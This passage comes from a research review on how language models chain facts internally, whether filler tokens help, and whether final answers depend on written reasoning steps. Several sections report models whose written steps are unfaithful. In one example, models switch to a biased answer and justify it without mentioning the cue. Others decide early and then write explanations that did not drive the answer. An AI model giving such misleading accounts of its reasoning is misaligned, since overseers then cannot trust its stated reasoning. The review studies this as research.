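However, scores also fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on translation and summarising. Some of the collapse on two-hop questions could therefore come from trouble recalling the individual facts rather than chaining them.

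On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the deletion did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that written text can hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

The lens also picked up intermediate results while Claude was copying an unrelated sentence, which bears on whether filler tokens can help.

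### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in January 2026. If a network answers hop by hop, the bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. Some studies had found this order, including ones that trained models on artificial multi-hop data, but most looked only at two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues used MQuAKE questions of up to four hops, keeping those for which GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had correctly answered both the full question and each fact it depends on.

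They applied Patchscopes at the end of the name that starts the chain, such as WALL-E, and again at the end of the question. For each entity, they recorded the first layer from which the model could generate its name. The table compares this layer for the first bridge entity, read at the starting name, and the final answer, read at the end of the question. The figures are for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

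| Hops | First bridge entity readable (average layer) | Final answer readable (average layer) | Questions on which the answer was readable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity on average, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. They say that two-hop questions do not show it, which is true of the averages, but the last column shows the answer coming first on more than a third of individual two-hop questions. That column excludes about half of the questions the model answered correctly, because Patchscopes never revealed one of the two names.

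Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call a recall-and-extract account. As the network reads the question, its shallow feed-forward layers recall many facts related to the words so far, including facts that belong to later hops. Attention in the deeper layers then picks out what the question needs. The answer's probability is a sum over the routes that lead to it:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop route) × P(answer | that route) + P(direct route) × P(answer | that route) + other routes

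In the WALL-E question, for example, the film's title and the word "headquarters" might make Emeryville a more likely answer before the network has identified Andrew Stanton or Pixar. Liu and colleagues compare this early recall to intuition because it can influence the final answer without being used in the earlier hops.

To see whether the early signals matter, they ran each question a second time with random noise added to the starting name. They then copied one activation from the noisy run into the normal run and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer:

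effect = P(answer in the normal run) − P(answer after the copy)

In GPT-J, disturbing shallow layers at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing them at the starting name, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the starting name mattered much more. Llama 3, the stronger model, therefore seems to have relied less on early recall at the end of the question. The test shows that information about the starting name had already reached the last few words and affected the answer, but it can't show that this information was the answer itself.

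The same account also applies to failures. When a model knew every fact but got the multi-hop question wrong, the later entities were harder to read from its shallow layers than when it answered correctly. In the deep layers, the correct answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities.

Liu and colleagues also reinterpret back-patching, arguing that moving activations to an earlier layer helps because it strengthens the early recall of later facts. Biran and colleagues had argued that it helps because the name would otherwise arrive too late for the second hop to use. Both explanations are consistent with the 66% of failures that Biran's team could repair.

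### How far the two accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. In Llama 3 8B, the inversion occurs around the fifth layer, less than a fifth of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens finds almost nothing at that depth in Claude, so Gurnee and colleagues' readings can neither confirm nor rule out an answer there.

Patchscopes may also make answers look earlier than they are. After the researchers copy an activation into the second prompt, the model keeps processing it and could complete a lookup that it had not yet made in the original question. Activations from shallow layers also tend to produce the names of well-known countries and cities, some of which will match the answer by chance. Liu and colleagues tried to remove such cases by keeping only the tenth of outputs most similar to the question. Llama 3 still showed the four-hop inversion, but the gap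 shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on how they chose the tenth. GPT-J's averages do not show the inversion on this comparison. On four-hop questions, its first bridge entity was readable at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

The inversion is also most common on the questions where shortcuts are most likely. If shortcuts explain why Llama did as well with four hops as with three, we should expect an early answer. The inversion would then be good evidence that a small model often skips hops, but we could learn little from it about what happens when a model does combine four facts.

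Gurnee and colleagues give stronger evidence that the model uses the intermediate answer, but they cover a narrower range of questions. Sonnet 4.5 could answer nearly all their two-hop prompts, so the experiments show how it succeeds on easy questions, not why models fail on harder ones. Every bridge entity in the set of 50 prompts was also a single token. For longer names, the researchers had to build a separate lens from passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words. With that lens, but not the original one, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the model and change its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

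About three in ten swaps failed in the larger models. When a swap fails, the lens may have missed the model's real representation of the bridge entity, or the model may have answered without using one. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly visible, which is consistent with either explanation.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are private. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried them with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. He reports the results in a set of invited reviews, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They reproduced several of the findings in Qwen, and Nanda was persuaded that models store intermediate results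 in a form that the lens can partly read.

The two-hop result held up only in part. Swapping the bridge entity had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. France and Paris may be so closely related inside the network that changing one partly changes the other. The model could then combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with the request for a capital, without first identifying France. The timing test counts against this explanation in Sonnet 4.5, but the explanation remains possible for Qwen. The arithmetic result did not replicate, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in his team's experiments or to Qwen being a weaker model.

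The two accounts are easier to reconcile if a model can follow several routes at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas and Austin. Swaps show that the route through the bridge entity exists and that the second hop can use it, but not how much that route contributes without intervention. On two-hop questions, even Llama 3 8B more often had the bridge entity readable first, and the deletion experiment suggests that Sonnet 4.5 usually needs such representations. Capable models therefore probably work out the bridge entity for many two-hop questions about familiar facts.

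Evidence on longer chains of facts is limited. Gurnee and colleagues' only example with two intermediate results is a sum, and Liu and colleagues' models were small and probably guessed often. Greenblatt's questions would allow a better test because their facts rarely appear together. In the chain from selenium to 34 to Kansas to the state's motto, researchers could replace Kansas with Texas inside a model that answers correctly. If the model works through the chain one step at a time, the number 34 should stay readable in the earlier layers and the answer should change to "Friendship", the motto of Texas.

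## Whether extra tokens without content can replace written sub-answers

When a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers, it adds the bridge entity to the text and gets more token positions for computation. Filler tokens, such as dots or counting, add only the positions, so testing them can show how much of the benefit comes from the extra computation.

### Early models gained nothing from filler

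Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a model's written steps with rows of ellipses and asked for the answer. In their illustration, the model calculates 5 factorial and answers 120 after its written steps but 100 after the ellipses. They concluded that the benefit of written steps did not seem to come from the extra computation alone.

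Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had models produce unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit, but GPT-4 seemed to benefit on GSM8K. A reader of Sachan's post suggested that the strange text might have routed the problem to a more capable part of GPT-4's network. If so, filler could raise accuracy without the network using the extra positions to work on the problem.

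Researchers also use Lanham's test to judge whether written steps are faithful. If a model gives the same answer when dots replace its steps, the content of those steps presumably wasn't needed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that this test does not agree with another common one, in which researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the model mentions it. The filler test is harder to interpret once models can use filler, because an unchanged answer may mean that the model did the same work while processing the dots, without writing it out.

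### Training a small model to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum:

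xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10), for some three different inputs

In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three inputs work, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Each dot can add a different pair of inputs in one layer, such as 10 + 73 = 83, and check in the next layer whether another input completes the triple, as 27 does here. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. A list of 12 inputs has 66 pairs, which the dots can handle at the same time.

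The model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them, it did much worse on long lists, even after five times as many training steps. But it did not learn to use the dots unless its training data also contained examples with the pair sums written out. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough.

Written steps for multi-hop questions depend on each other in this way, since the model cannot look up the spouse until it has identified the performer. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although they saw no barrier in principle. They also pointed out that a transformer with filler remains within TC⁰, so filler may let it solve more of the problems in that class, but not problems outside it.

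### Newer models benefit without special training

On Greenblatt's multi-hop questions, by contrast, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 14 percentage points with two hops and 16 with three. Claude Opus 4 also gained 14 points with two hops, but only 2 with three, where its accuracy remained close to guessing. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as counting.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already reported the same effect in mathematics, using 907 fairly easy competition problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them directly, 51.0% after counting to 300, and 51.2% when the prompt stated the problem five times.

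Telling a model it has "extra space to process the problem" might improve its answers even if the filler tokens have no effect. Greenblatt tested this by including that wording without the filler, and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, about the same as its baseline without filler. When he included the filler but called it a distraction, the model scored 51.1%. The improvement therefore came from the tokens rather than the wording, and rows of dots or meaningless Latin worked nearly as well as numbers.

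In the same tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from filler, so the 2023 findings were probably correct for the models available then. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, which Greenblatt tested only with repeated problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not clearly benefit from filler, even though it came out later, in 2025.

Filler can also lower scores. On a set of generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53% to 32% with filler but rose to 68% when the problem was repeated instead. The drop is surprising because the model gained so much on multi-hop questions, and Greenblatt does not explain it.

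Repeating the question differs slightly from adding filler, because the repeated words are about the question. A transformer processes text from left to right, so when it first processes "spouse" in the Imagine question, it has not yet reached the song title. In the second copy, every word comes after the complete question. Still, repetition helped the best Claude models no more than counting did, though weaker models tended to gain more from repetition.

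### What the network computes over the dots

These experiments show that filler helps but not how. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They chose four tasks with an intermediate value that they could look for:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, direct → filler | Kimi K2, direct → filler |
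|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in an unstated name | Last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve linked equations | Work out one variable from another, then use it | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

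The letter task is the most similar to an ordinary two-hop question, with Chandigarh as the bridge entity. The equation prompts supply every number, so they test sequential calculation rather than memory. Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations. The filler scores come from filler lengths that worked well, since very long filler lowered accuracy again.

Brauer and colleagues also found that filler placed before the question did not help, evidently because the network can use the extra positions only after it has processed the question. When the filler came after the question, the answer position attended less to the question and more to the filler, while the filler positions attended to the question. Information thus passed through the filler on its way to the answer.

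The researchers read the filler positions with the logit lens. When the model had to add two atomic numbers, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later dots. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

To find these values without knowing them in advance, they collected the words and numbers that stood out at the filler positions compared with other questions. They gave the top 50 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it what the model had been working on. Across the tasks and models, Claude's first two guesses contained the intermediate values for 82% to 94% of the questions the model had answered correctly.

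Those figures partly depend on clues in the list. When the researchers replaced the two atomic numbers with random ones, Claude still recovered both in 39% of cases for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi, presumably from the names of elements. The equations are a cleaner test because their invented variable names and random numbers offer no such clues. There, the middle variable's value was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases, and Claude's help did not improve the result.

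### Moving the contents of the dots

A value that can be read from the filler dots may still play no part in the answer. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching that copies only what later positions can read from the dots, replacing one question's contents with another's. One question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the other for a different person's age at death plus 93. If the answer depends on a value held at the dots, the patch should make the model more likely to give the other question's answer.

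With 100 dots, the transplant typically moved that answer from 96th to 11th in DeepSeek's ranking of possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the other answer rose from 236th to 15th and ranked first in 6% of cases.

A further test showed that the location of the values matters. For the sum of two facts, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where they could often read the first number. This produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. The other 41 positions had little effect.

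The transplants show that the dots hold values that influence the answer, but the low rate of complete changes suggests that much of the computation happens elsewhere. The answer position can still attend to the question directly and may compute the original answer that way. A damaged calculation can also produce a third answer that fits neither question, which was the most common kind of change on the equations.

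### Failures with both facts present

When a model had to add two facts, the same readings differed between its wrong and right answers. With ten dots, both atomic numbers were among DeepSeek's top two numbers in 55% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% of its right ones. The total was among the top two in 2% of the wrong answers, compared with 22% of the right ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern.

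A model that had computed the total would probably have given it as the answer, so the missing total is not surprising. The presence of both facts is more informative, because it shows that the network retrieved what it needed and failed to combine it. The compositionality gap is supposed to measure this failure from the model's answers alone. The two numbers may be easier to read in wrong answers only because no total takes one of the top places.

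For the capitals, by contrast, the name was harder to read when a model gave the wrong letter than when it gave the right one, by 10 percentage points for DeepSeek and 16 for Kimi. Some of those failures probably happened at the first hop. Brauer and colleagues describe checking that the model knew each fact in the single-fact task but describe no such check for the capitals, so the model may not have known some of them.

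### A single pass spread over more positions

The linked equations also allowed the researchers to compare filler with written steps. In one example, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the question asks for twice *cad* minus 29. The model has to compute

50 → 100 → 79 → 158 → 129

They read these values inside DeepSeek V3 under three conditions, using 500 problems in each:

| Condition | Where the values appear |
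|---|---|
| No filler | At the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones |
| 25 dots | In the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots |
| Written steps | Each value just before the place where the model writes it |

With filler tokens, the calculation still moves up through a single stack of layers, whereas writing out the sub-answer 79 lets the next pass start again at the first layer. Brauer and colleagues based this comparison on a visual summary of one task in one model, so they do not claim to have shown that the two methods are different algorithms. Still, we would expect this pattern from the architecture, because filler adds almost nothing to opaque serial depth.

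Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek's accuracy on equations that have to be solved in order. Even with enough layers to solve the whole chain, the network can fail by picking the wrong variable or representing a number too imprecisely. Extra positions might help by letting it look up several definitions at once or hold the same number in more than one place, but nobody has shown which of these happens. Either would help on a two-hop question for which the network has enough layers, but not on one where it identifies the bridge entity in too late a layer for the second lookup.

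Filler can also help when the model writes it. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, scored 29% on the equations without filler, 39% when it wrote 25 dots, and 46% when it counted to 25. These scores exclude attempts that did not follow the required format.

### Gains that do not depend on seeing the question

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, give reasons to doubt that all of the gain comes from work on the question. They tested 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, colours and animal names. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code, none of which required recalling facts.

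The best kind of filler varied with the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt, which suggests that filler does not help only by adding token positions. Counting helped Claude Opus 4.5 more than any other filler, raising its multiplication score from 72% to 82%, but it did not help Alibaba's Qwen3-235B when the prompt contained ten examples. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen's accuracy when the prompt had no examples but raised it when the prompt had ten.

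Some of these differences have little to do with calculation. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 91% to almost zero on multiplication when the filler was a list of animals. It had started producing long outputs instead of short answers. Apparent gains can be misleading too. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to improve by 30 percentage points on arithmetic with counting, but it reasoned in words in about 90% of its replies. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining ones may have been for easier problems.

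The most direct evidence comes from blocking attention. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without examples and prevented the filler positions from reading anything earlier in the prompt:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Counting | 60.9% |
| Counting, with the filler unable to read the question | 60.7% |

The filler positions had no access to the numbers being multiplied, so they cannot have done any of the multiplication, but the gain remained. The filler may have changed how the answer position divided its attention, or helped by moving the answer further from the question.

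This is a small gain in a model that benefits little from filler. The scores also varied a lot between experiments. In a second set of runs with the same kind of filler, Qwen scored about 42% without filler and 47% with it, and blocking again did not remove the gain. The researchers do not explain why the starting score was so much lower in the second set.

Filler can help in more than one way, so the result is consistent with the transplants. In DeepSeek V3, the dots carried values specific to each question, and changing those values changed the answer. The dots also helped Qwen with multiplication, but without carrying such values. We don't know how much each effect contributes in Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4, because outside researchers cannot inspect their internal activations.

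In Greenblatt's tests on adding recalled facts, repeating the question five times raised Opus 4.5's score from 65% to 85% without worked examples. With ten examples and five repeats, it scored 86%, so the examples added almost nothing once the question was repeated. Because the examples come before the question, the model cannot work on the question while reading them. Repetition may therefore help partly by making the task clearer.

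### How much of the benefit filler recovers

To compare filler with written steps, we can ask what share of the improvement from written steps a model also gets from filler:

share recovered = (accuracy with filler − direct accuracy) / (accuracy with written steps − direct accuracy)

All three scores are available for Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's competition problems. On the multi-hop questions, Greenblatt measured written reasoning only for Opus 4.5, so the rows for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 use an assumed score of 95%, which Opus 4.5 exceeded.

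| Model and questions | Direct | Filler | Written steps | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition mathematics | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% | 95% (assumed) | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% | 95% (assumed) | 21% |
| Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% | 95% (assumed) | 18% |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% | 95% (assumed) | 2% |

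The assumption does not affect the shares much. If Gemini scored only 90% on two-hop questions with written steps, its share would be 32% instead of 29%.

Filler's shorter length does not fully explain why it does worse than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning on the mathematics problems, far more than it takes to count to 300. But counting to 1,000 raised its score only to 51.5%, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%. Baherwani and colleagues also describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from written steps on the same problems, though they give no figures for the written steps.

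Extra positions therefore explain perhaps a fifth to a third of the benefit of written steps on two-hop questions in these two models, and less if some of the gain from filler comes from a clearer prompt or a shift in attention. Models trained to use filler might recover more of the benefit, as Pfau's small transformer did. But results on longer chains suggest a limit, because accuracy with filler still dropped steeply with more hops, while accuracy with written steps hardly changed.

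Most of the benefit must then come from what the model writes. Computation still matters, because writing a name also lets the model do more computation in sequence, which filler hardly does.

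## Whether the final answer depends on the written sub-answers

If written steps help mainly through their content, changing a sub-answer should change the final answer. The most direct test is to replace "John Lennon" with "David Bowie" in the model's text and see whether the model then answers "Iman".

### Replacing a bridge entity

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on chains of two to six hops. The prompt listed facts about invented names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model had to write each bridge entity on a numbered line before answering. The researchers then replaced one bridge entity, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. The prompt also included the facts needed to continue from the replacement, so each change led to one predictable answer.

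Alibaba's Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88% of 873 cases, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so in 68%. Both figures cover only questions that the model had first answered correctly and in the required format, which were 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one.

Questions about real people might give lower figures. A model that has learned who recorded "Imagine", for example, might not follow a line that credits David Bowie. Here the replacement contradicted nothing the model had learned, and the model could read the next fact from the list instead of recalling it.

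A model might also follow the altered line only to keep its text consistent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore repeated the test with activation patching. They left the written name unchanged and replaced the activations at its position in layer 8 of 36 with those from a run in which the model wrote the other name. The answer changed as predicted in 77% of cases. Patching a random position had this effect about 11% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did.

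The researchers conclude that editing the text overstates the causal role of written steps by about 11 percentage points. However, some of that gap may come from an incomplete patch. When they patched the underlying fact in the list and let the model write all its steps afresh, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases, fewer than with edited text. Later positions could also still access the original name from the layers below the patch.

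The two models differed most on long chains. Patching worked on 75–79% of Qwen3-4B's steps at every chain length, but in Qwen3-1.7B the success rate fell from 68% with two hops to 30% with six. Two models are too few to establish a trend with model size, but the result shows that a model can write out a chain and still make little use of it.

### Tasks that leave the model another route

Sub-answers have less influence when the model can reach a conclusion without them. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models check factual claims by answering yes-or-no sub-questions and then giving a verdict. A fixed rule linked the sub-answers to the verdict, so the researchers could flip sub-answers and know which verdict should follow. On average, the original verdict matched the model's own sub-answers about 70% of the time. The verdict matched the sub-answers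 both before and after they were flipped less than half the time. Without any sub-questions, the models judged 82% of the claims correctly.

In another of their tasks, the model traced the variables in a short program and then gave its output. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, gave an output matching its own trace 74% of the time but followed an altered trace only 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could presumably work out the output from the code.

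Grading chemistry answers produced the opposite pattern. The models marked six to eight criteria as met or unmet and added up the points. They were unlikely to find the right grade another way, since average accuracy without the criteria was 27%. The three largest models gave a grade that matched the altered criteria 77% to 86% of the time.

In some of the failures, the models used the sub-answers but misapplied the rule. Most of the inconsistency disappeared when the models could pass the sub-answers to an external program that calculated the decision. Stronger instructions to use the sub-answers helped much less. The models also followed newly introduced errors more readily than corrections of their own errors, so correcting a model's steps may not be a reliable way to steer it.

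Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the loss of confidence after a change, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. Their margin is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one:

loss = 100 × (margin with original steps − margin after the change) / |margin with original steps|

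One experiment on multi-hop logic puzzles replaced an entity in one step and removed all the later steps. The margin fell by 84% on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 21% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. It grew by 52% for Gemma 2 9B, even though that model had answered 99% of the puzzles correctly with its steps intact. Gemma evidently had another way to reach the answer. We can't tell how much of its gain came from the wrong entity and how much from the missing steps, because the experiment changed both at once.

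A model may also correct the altered line. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that plants flawed reasoning in a model's response, distinguishes three reactions. The model may follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without acknowledging the error. The benchmark classes only the last as unfaithful. If a model writes "No, Lennon recorded Imagine" and then answers "Yoko Ono", its answer contradicts the altered line but agrees with the text as a whole. Counting this only as an unchanged answer would wrongly suggest that the text had no effect.

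### Earlier tests of written steps

In 2023, researchers began altering models' written steps to test whether the final answers depend on them. Lanham and colleagues cut the steps short, inserted mistakes into them, or replaced them with ellipses. The effect on the answer varied widely between tasks, and larger models often depended less on their steps.

In one test, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. Models often switched to A on new questions and wrote reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. Written steps can therefore omit something that influenced the answer. The steps may still have affected the answer, since writing reasons for A may have made the model more likely to choose it.

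In tests that included multi-hop questions, Boshi Wang and colleagues put invalid reasoning into the worked examples and found that models kept more than 80% of the performance they had with valid reasoning. The examples still had to be relevant to the question and keep their steps in a sensible order. This finding concerns what models learn from examples, and a model shown invalid reasoning can still write valid steps of its own and rely on them.

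### Answering each sub-question in a separate context

Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to make models depend more on their sub-answers by restricting what the model could see. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model sees the whole question throughout, so it could settle on an answer first and write the steps to fit. Their method, factored decomposition, has three stages:

1. The model splits the question into sub-questions, such as "Who performed Imagine?"
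2. It answers each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. A later sub-question can include an earlier answer, as in "Who is John Lennon's spouse?"
3. It receives the original question together with the sub-questions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

The model answers the sub-question about Lennon's spouse in a context that does not mention "Imagine", so a memorised link between the song and Ono cannot influence the answer. A misleading hint in the original question cannot influence the answer either, unless the model copies it into the sub-question.

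The researchers compared this method with ordinary written steps and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single context. They used four question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA, and applied Lanham's and Turpin's tests. When the model answered the sub-questions in separate contexts, shortening or corrupting the reasoning changed the final answer more often, and misleading hints in the prompt had less effect.

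Factored decomposition was more accurate than direct answering but less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought. Separate contexts remove useful information as well as misleading information. If the model asks "Who was his spouse?" without saying who "he" is, nothing in the next context identifies him. The single-context version lost less accuracy but also gained less faithfulness.

The method protects the sub-answers better than the final answer, because in the third stage the model sees the original question again and can still answer it from memory.

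### Right answers after wrong sub-answers

If the final answer depends on the sub-answers, wrong sub-answers should usually lead to wrong final answers. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models to write steps that a program could check. One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University. The model first had to write the relation between the two periods ("during"), then copy the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

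The researchers trained one version of each model on correct steps, another on deliberately wrong steps followed by correct answers, and a third to answer without steps. The table shows final-answer accuracy on CoTempQA, the dataset that contains the Hasratyan question.

| Model | No steps | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
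| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

Wrong steps did little harm, and the two smallest models gave better answers with wrong steps than with correct ones. But this training rewarded the models for ignoring the steps, because a wrong step always came before a right answer. The result shows that a model can learn to write steps it does not use, but not that ordinary training has this effect.

The wrong steps were also often partly right. Even after training on them, Qwen3-1.7B copied the relevant fact in 57% of its responses. In any case, none of the three models did better with correct steps than with no steps.

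On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, models trained on correct steps gave the right answer about 94% of the time, but roughly three-quarters of those right answers followed written steps that contained an error. Models that had learned to answer without steps scored 97–98%, so the models trained on steps could evidently solve the puzzles without help from what they wrote.

A broader comparison also found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between faithful steps and correct answers on mathematical and multi-hop tasks. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) mapped which earlier steps each line logically needs and compared these with the steps that the model's predictions depended on. They counted a mismatch as unfaithfulness.

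*Omanic* tests longer chains, using 967 questions that each come with four sub-questions and their answers. It asks the sub-questions one at a time, so the results show how earlier errors affect later answers, but not what a model writes in a continuous chain of thought. Without written reasoning, models got the last sub-question wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to build on their own earlier answers, compared with 28.3% when they received the correct ones.

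That increase is modest given that three leading commercial models got the third sub-question wrong 13–15% of the time and could have carried those errors forward. The test offered four possible answers, which may have let a model recover from an earlier mistake by rejecting options that did not fit.

*Omanic* also sorts the full questions by how many sub-questions a model answered wrongly. Written steps raised accuracy by 21.9 percentage points when the model got all four sub-questions right, but made no difference when it got three wrong. This fits the idea that the steps help by bringing together facts the model already knows, but questions with several unknown facts may also be harder in other ways.

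### Answers that settle before the text does

Recent arguments that written steps are a display rest largely on timing. If a model has its answer before it starts to write, the text cannot be how it found the answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final choice from its activations. They also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and they asked a second model to judge from the text alone whether the first had reached an answer.

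On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, but the second model could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Stopping the models early cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux with similar accuracy, but by only 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

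They also found that remarks such as "wait" and sudden changes of direction occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift between answers, so both seem to accompany real uncertainty.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence they wrote. Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The 32% includes tasks that only required choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, it changed in about half of cases.

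The first answer in each of these sequences is a direct answer, since the model gives it before writing anything. If the answer never changes, the model would have given the same answer without steps. This does not show whether the steps played any part in the answer when the model did write them.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) focused on responses to mathematics, logic and science questions where the written steps helped. They discarded every response in which the model's direct answer was already right or the steps added little confidence. In the rest, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump on one set of mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the next largest. That model reached the boundary 43–68% of the way through its text, depending on the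 dataset, while Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23%.

To test the two sides of the boundary, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, text before the boundary altered | Answer unchanged, text after the boundary altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly affects the answer. The text after it matters less, but heavily altering it still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is uneven, because the model could still read the intact first part when the researchers altered the second.

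If the final answer depends on the written sub-answers, we would expect a commitment boundary partway through the text. Suppose a model cannot answer the Imagine question directly but knows that Lennon's spouse was Ono. Its confidence in the final answer should jump as soon as it writes "John Lennon". It might not need anything it writes after that, including the sentence about the marriage, but it would still have needed the sub-answer.

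### Whether a readable answer is a decision

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon questioned what probes detect. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If a model is about to write that Lennon first married Cynthia Powell, a probe might read "Cynthia Powell" from its activations even though the model has not chosen her as its answer. When the next name happens to be the final answer, the same probe would seem to have found an early decision.

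Han and colleagues trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer. They used a synthetic task with several candidates and read the activations just before the model first named a wrong one, when it had not yet named the right one.

| Model | Next candidate named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% (23%) | 22% (19%) |
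| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% (24%) | 24% (19%) |

The probe could decode the final answer only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was at chance 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and reached 86% one token before.

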